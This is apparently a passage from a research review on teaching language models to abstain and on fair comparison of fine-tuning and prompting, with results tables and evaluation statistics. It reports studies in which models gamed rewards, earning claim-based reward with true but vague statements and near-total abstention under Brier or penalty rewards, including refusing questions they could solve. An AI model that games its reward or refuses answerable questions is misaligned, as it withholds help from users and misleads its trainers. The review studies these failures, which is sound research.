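With the mixed version, there were 2 to 4 fewer correct answers per hundred solvable problems. The largest losses, up to 10 points, were on a small set of competition problems. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until unsolvable problems made up 30% of the training set. When they made up 50%, Llama's accuracy on solvable problems was about 11 points lower than when the training set had none.

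The SelfAware results don't establish that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, which is how Song and colleagues interpret them. Every question in SelfAware is unanswerable, and the study didn't include a comparison set of answerable factual questions, so a model that refused all factual questions would have scored 100%. Recognizing that a problem lacks a number is also different from recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge, such as having forgotten who won a prize. On solvable problems, the new reward still gave nothing for "I don't know", which encouraged guessing when a model couldn't find the answer.

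*Abstain-R1* (2026) goes further in the same direction. On an answerable question, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. On an unanswerable one, a refusal earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is wrong with the question. This is a sensible way to discourage needless refusals when the problem lies in the question, but it would teach a model to guess when it lacks the facts to answer.

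### Rewarding "I don't know" as much as a right answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded abstention on ordinary questions too. For each reply, a search program retrieved passages from web pages collected beforehand, and a second model checked the reply against those passages. Their "binary retrieval-augmented reward" was 0 if anything in the reply contradicted the passages and 1 otherwise, so a right answer and "I don't know" both earned 1.

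If only reward mattered, the safest policy would be never to answer. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of the model's distance from the starting model, discourages this because the starting model nearly always answered. The model can earn more reward with the smallest penalty by changing only the replies that are likely to be wrong. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative replies.

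Qwen3-8B was trained on real user requests and tested on PopQA, which asks mainly about little-known people and things. The prompt allowed "I don't know" both before and after training. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of questions to 26.8%, and abstentions rose to 55.2%. Accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Random abstention would have left it at 22.3%, so the model was fairly good at choosing which questions to answer.

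The number of right answers still fell, from about 20.4 per hundred questions to 18.0. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it fell from about 48.8 to 44.2, while wrong answers fell from 50.0 to 28.3. The model seems to have kept its factual knowledge, since accuracy barely changed when the prompt required a guess. It was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after on PopQA, and 48.2% and 48.8% on GPQA.

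In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This is a much better trade-off than Becker and colleagues got by rewriting training replies, which removed about half of the supported claims, though they used a different model and checker.

Other kinds of training were less effective. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's most factual replies left PopQA errors at 70.4%, and DPO left them at 65.2%. A reward based on the share of supported claims lowered them to 43.6%, but the model's score on a general helpfulness test dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. Under the binary reward, the score was 53.9. Chen and colleagues found that the model had learned to obtain the claim-based reward by making true but vague or irrelevant statements.

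### When a penalty for errors silences the model

One obvious training reward is the scoring rule that Kalai and his co-authors recommend for tests: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) notes that with a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 50%. But *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained this way often end up abstaining on every question.

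Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how training can make a model decline even questions it would probably get right. For example, a training set might contain 80 hard questions, on which the model has a 30% chance of being right, and 20 easy ones, on which it has a 90% chance. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering loses an average of 0.4 points on each hard question and gains 0.8 on each easy one, for a total of −32 + 16 = −16. The model would score best by answering only the easy questions. But if training mostly adjusts a general readiness to answer that applies to all the questions, the reward makes the model less likely to answer the easy ones too.

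The model then has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability a, the effect of the reward on its readiness to answer is proportional to a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The KL penalty's pull back toward the starting model shrinks by the same factor, so it does little once the model has almost stopped answering. The training curve still looks healthy because the average reward rises from below zero to zero as the answers disappear. In the group's tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions that it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model did the same but later recovered.

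A common training method also changes the penalty for errors, because it samples a group of replies to each question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one error, the error's scaled score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. A developer who chose 4.5 so that the model would answer only when more than 82% confident gets a threshold of 50% instead.

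Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer and report a confidence c. Its reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a separate reward for being right. If the chance of being right is 70%, the first part averages 0.79 for reporting 70% and only 0.70 for reporting 100%, so the model gets a higher reward for reporting the true probability. The developer applies a confidence threshold when the model is in use and can change it without retraining. In their experiments, this method improved both accuracy and calibration, and the model answered more questions.

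When a model is trained for calibration, a separate reward for correct answers is probably essential, because without it the model can get a perfect calibration score by deliberately giving no answer and reporting 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports what looks like this failure. Qwen3-4B abstained on 3% of mathematics problems before training and on 99% after training with a Brier reward. It abstained on under 1% with another reward in the same study.

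### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can tell it how errors will be penalized. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) stated in the prompt that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Under this scoring, a model should answer when its confidence p is above 70%, because its expected score, p − (1 − p), is then above 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it guess, to see how many right answers it had withheld.

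On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions without these instructions and 56% with them. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%, but it withheld 19% of the answers it would have got right. When told only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and withheld 53% of its right answers. Llama 3 8B answered almost nothing with the same instruction. Pan and colleagues also found that firmer wording changed how often models abstained much more than how well they chose when to abstain.

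Each part of the prompt had some effect. GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions when the prompt left out the payoffs, 68% when it left out the principles, and only 25% when it left out the request for a confidence score.

However, the model did not follow the best policy for the payoffs. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made it answer only when its confidence was above 99%, but the share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the payoff for abstaining to 40 should have stopped it from answering at all, but it still gave 68% of the right answers it was capable of. Stated payoffs seem to work as a general hint that abstaining is acceptable, so users can't set a precise confidence threshold with them.

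A developer who wants a threshold can sort answers by the model's stated confidence and keep the top ones. When Zong and colleagues kept 56% of GPT-5 mini's answers this way, 32% were wrong, slightly fewer than with the payoff prompt. The model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 17 points over all questions, but sorting uses only the order of the confidence scores. For Llama 3 8B, the payoff prompt did better, with 52% of answers wrong compared with 57% for sorting.

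### What abstaining costs

The table converts the published results to answers per hundred questions. The last column shows what the exchange would have been if the model had abstained at random.

| Method, model and test | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right lost per 100 wrong avoided | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.4 → 18.0 | 71.2 → 26.8 | 5 | 29 |
| Binary reward, Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.8 → 44.2 | 50.0 → 28.3 | 21 | 98 |
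| Stated payoffs, GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 45.3 → 36.4 | 51.7 → 20.0 | 28 | 88 |
| Stated payoffs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, PopQA | 55.5 → 47.9 | 44.4 → 22.7 | 35 | 125 |
| Stated payoffs, Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 30.5 → 21.7 | 65.8 → 23.0 | 21 | 46 |
| "Say I don't know", GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 45.3 → 22.6 | 51.7 → 6.4 | 50 | 88 |

The first row looks so good partly because a model that is mostly wrong has few right answers to lose. Even allowing for that, the trained model was better at choosing when to abstain than the prompted ones. It lost about a fifth as many right answers as random abstention would have, compared with roughly a third to a half for models prompted with stated payoffs. No study has tried both methods on the same model, so the difference could also come from the models. The table leaves out Song's mathematics results because the paper doesn't report how many wrong answers on solvable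 problems turned into refusals.

For GPT-5 mini, stating the payoffs is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 28% as much harm as a right answer does good. Switching to the simple "I don't know" instruction avoids another 13.6 wrong answers per hundred questions but loses another 13.8 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good.

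## What makes a comparison of the three settings fair

Published studies disagree on whether fine-tuning or in-context learning works better. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reviewed these studies and attributed much of the disagreement to unequal set-ups. Several studies that favored fine-tuning had used models of different sizes or given one method more examples. Two that favored in-context learning had fine-tuned only briefly, one for a single epoch and the other for two to five.

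### A small fine-tuned model against a large prompted one

Fine-tuning a very large model is expensive, so older comparisons often compared a prompted GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (350 million). If GPT-3 did better, its size could have been the reason.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) compares the two methods using the same family of base models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each method got 16 examples, and the researchers repeated every test with ten different sets of examples. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two methods did about equally well on questions from the same collection as the examples. The researchers also used a harder test in which shared words are misleading. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge".

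The table shows the fine-tuned model's lead over the prompted model on the harder test, in percentage points, after 16 examples from the RTE dataset. A minus sign means the prompted model was ahead.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned 125M | Fine-tuned 6.7B | Fine-tuned 13B | Fine-tuned 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B | 0 | +12 | +14 | +9 |
| 13B | −4 | +9 | +11 | +5 |
| 30B | −11 | +2 | +3 | −2 |

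At equal size, fine-tuning was 12 points ahead of prompting at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 ahead at 13 billion, while prompting was 2 ahead at 30 billion. Comparing the largest prompted model with the smallest fine-tuned one would instead put prompting 11 points ahead.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning beats prompting for the largest model, but these results don't support that. For the table, the researchers stopped training at the point with the best score on ordinary questions, but for their main figure they picked the point with the best score on the harder test. The second choice makes fine-tuning look better than it would in practice, where nobody knows the test results in advance.

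Ghosh's group ran a more controlled comparison on 18 base models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models had to learn an artificial language, made of strings of digits that follow a hidden grammar, so pretraining could not have taught them any of it. The researchers used the same example strings for fine-tuning and in-context learning, and gave no instructions in either. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a correct string than to one with a single mistake.

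On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning did better in most models, although prompting came close in three of them, including Qwen2.5-7B. Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on languages with one to five changed grammar rules. The two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. But when the researchers repeated the comparison on English sentence pairs, fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text.

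Neither study tested facts, which a model can't work out from examples the way it can a grammar rule.

*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a matched comparison on factual questions by testing three instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on each set of questions. Three methods that train only a small correction to the weights raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.1 points on Natural Questions and 2.6 to 6.1 points on TriviaQA. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, the models already answered about 90% of questions correctly and gained at most 1.6 points. Training all the weights gave nearly the same accuracy.

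These gains are much smaller than the 15 points that examples in the prompt added to the Natural Questions score of GPT-3, a base model. Hu's models could already answer questions, and another language model graded their answers by meaning, so there was less for fine-tuning to correct.

Fine-tuning also produced a larger change that accuracy doesn't measure: wrong answers became easier to detect from how much a model's answers varied or from the probability the model gave them. One such measure became 14 points better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hu and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to more uniform answer lengths, so it doesn't show that the models became better at judging when they were wrong.

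### Test questions that repeat the training questions

Fine-tuned models gain most on questions that resemble their training data, and some test questions nearly duplicate training questions. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) checked 1,000 test questions from each of three collections and found that between 28% and 34% had a near-duplicate in the training set. One test question asks who "plays" Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie*, and a training question asks who "does" it. The answers to 58–72% of all the test questions also appeared in the training data.

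The table shows how this affected the fine-tuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters that OpenAI compared with GPT-3.

| Test questions | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.6% | 44.7% |
| Question repeated from training | 77.2% | 82.1% |
| Only the answer repeated | 22.2% | 44.5% |
| Neither repeated | 9.4% | 22.0% |

On Natural Questions, T5 scored about 7 points higher than few-shot GPT-3. But these figures imply that T5 got only 15–17% right once the repeated questions are left out. GPT-3 might also score lower on the remaining questions, which may be harder, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3 has more factual knowledge than T5. Still, T5's lead could come entirely from fine-tuning on questions that also appear in the test.

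A program can answer some test questions correctly just by repeating answers from the training data. A simple search program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer was right on 26.7% of Natural Questions. BART, a smaller fine-tuned model, got 26.5%.

Repeated questions aren't always a flaw, because a company's customers may ask the same things every day, and a model that has memorized the answers is then useful. But its high score is weak evidence of how well it will answer new questions.

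Even when a test shares no questions with the training data, it can be close to that data in style. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained models to grade answers from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque. One test was made the same way as the training data, with GPT models writing both the answers and the scores. In the other, humans scored the answers. The table gives the correlation between the models' grades and the reference scores in English, where a correlation of 1 is perfect.

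| Model | Similar test, zero-shot | Similar test, fine-tuned | Different test, zero-shot | Different test, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The small fine-tuned model beat the large zero-shot one on the similar test, but the large zero-shot model was clearly the best of the four on the different test. After fine-tuning, the large model gave the top score too often, and its factuality grades agreed less with human grades.

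Some figures differ between the paper's tables. The fine-tuned 70B model's correlation on the similar test is 0.83 in one table, and the zero-shot 70B model's correlation on the different test is 0.52 in another. Even with this lower figure, the zero-shot model is ahead on the different test. The two tests also differ in who gave the reference scores, so fine-tuning may have taught the models to grade like GPT, which would help only on the similar test.

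### How much the prompt matters

A zero-shot result depends on the prompt as well as the model. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tested five open models with five kinds of prompt and counted answers with factual or logical errors. On average, 38.3% of answers to vague prompts had such errors, compared with 18.1% of answers to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. This 20-point difference is more than three times the largest gain from fine-tuning in Hu's experiments.

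The study probably exaggerates the effect of vagueness, because its "vague" category includes misleading prompts, such as one in which the user says they think the Swiss capital is Geneva. A model that repeats this mistake may still be able to recall that the capital is Bern. The paper is also inconsistent. One figure caption says that the type of prompt changes the error rate only weakly, and the paper reports results for GPT-4 but lists it among the models not tested.

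Rewording an instruction seems to matter much less. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same tasks in 12 wordings. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when a program scored the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged whether Gemma's written answers were right, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

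Hua's group also had people check GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions. For 88% of the questions, the answers were either right with all 12 wordings or wrong with all 12. Hua's prompts changed only the wording and format, so this result is consistent with the large effect of a false hint or a request for reasoning.

Rigid grading can make a model look sensitive to its prompt when only the form of its answers has changed. It can also make examples or fine-tuning look better or worse than they are. In the medical fine-tuning experiment with Llama, for instance, most of the apparent forgetting was a change in answer format.

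### What 100 questions can show

Many differences between settings are too small to detect with a short test. If a model gets a share p of n questions wrong, the usual estimate of the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 25 errors on 100 questions, the standard error of the error rate is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100), or 4.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 8.5 points, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16.5% to 33.5%. Narrowing the interval to 2 points each way would take about 1,800 questions.

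Using the same questions for both settings helps. Suppose a prompted model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong and a fine-tuned one gets 15 wrong. If they answered different questions, the difference is 10 points, give or take 11, so there may be no real difference at all. Now suppose they answered the same questions. Both were wrong on 12, only the prompted model was wrong on another 13, and only the fine-tuned model was wrong on another 3. The standard error of the difference is then

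√(13 + 3 − (13 − 3)² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 = 3.9 points

The interval is now 10 ± 7.6 points, which excludes zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply such statistical methods to language model tests.

The simple formula fails on very small tests. If a model makes no errors in 20 summaries, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 0% to 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and warns that test questions are often related. In the hospital studies, for example, several errors could come from one patient's confusing notes, so treating every statement as independent would make the results look too certain.

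Reporting only the best of several results adds another error. If a team tests ten prompts that all have a true error rate of 25%, each on a different set of 100 questions, the lowest measured rate will be almost 7 points too low on average. Testing all ten on the same questions reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The team should choose a prompt on one set of questions and measure its error rate on another.

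Asking more questions also doesn't reduce the variation between sets of examples. On one collection of sentence pairs, Mosbach's largest prompted model did well on the harder test with only four of the ten sets, so a team that tried just one set could have reported either success or failure.

### Who marks the answers

Language models now grade most large tests, and they grade short factual answers very reliably. In Hu's study, five people labeled 100 trivia answers, and their labels matched GPT-5 mini's 99% of the time.

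Agreement is lower when the grader has to compare a statement with a source. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three models that judged whether sources supported the claims in AI search answers. The models agreed with one human annotator on 90–95% of claims and with another on 80–90%. The two annotators labeled different claims, but at least part of the gap came from borderline claims, which GPT-5.2 judged more strictly than the second annotator did.

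A grader can also be wrong mostly in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, the grader agreed with humans on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected another 10.8% that humans had accepted, often because they were right but not specific enough, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which humans had rejected. As a result, the grader marked 62% of GPT-4o's answers as right, while humans marked 72% as right.

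If the grader is equally strict with every setting, the ranking may still be correct. But fine-tuning changes how long and how specific answers are, which may affect how often the grader rejects correct ones. The legal grader rejected 15% of the answers that humans accepted. Suppose it rejected 15% of a prompted model's correct answers but only 5% of a fine-tuned model's. If humans found each model right 72% of the time, the grader would report about 61% for the prompted model and 68% for the fine-tuned one. People therefore need to check a sample of answers from each setting, preferably without knowing which setting produced them.

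Researchers can also fit a grader too closely to the answers they use to check it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers adjusted a grading prompt for DeepSeek until its scores for faithfulness to a source matched human labels better. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.56 on the answers used for the adjustment but 0.35 on new ones. For another model, Kimi, it was 0.71 on both.

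An imperfect grader does little harm if it grades only a few cases. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports 80.4% agreement between a model and a human on errors in citations, but simple text matching settled 94.1% of the fields without the model. Replacing the model's labels with the human's in the checked sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

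### What a comparison should report

A comparison should start from the same base model and list every round of training each version has had, including instruction tuning. All versions should answer the same questions, and neither the training data nor the demonstrations should contain near-duplicates of those questions. If people will use the model on other kinds of question, the test should include some of those too.

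Researchers should test each setting with several prompts and report the range of results as well as the average. They should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that readers can decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer.

Researchers should test the model on held-out facts before and after fine-tuning, using more than one question format. The zero-shot and in-context settings don't need this test because prompting doesn't change the model's weights.
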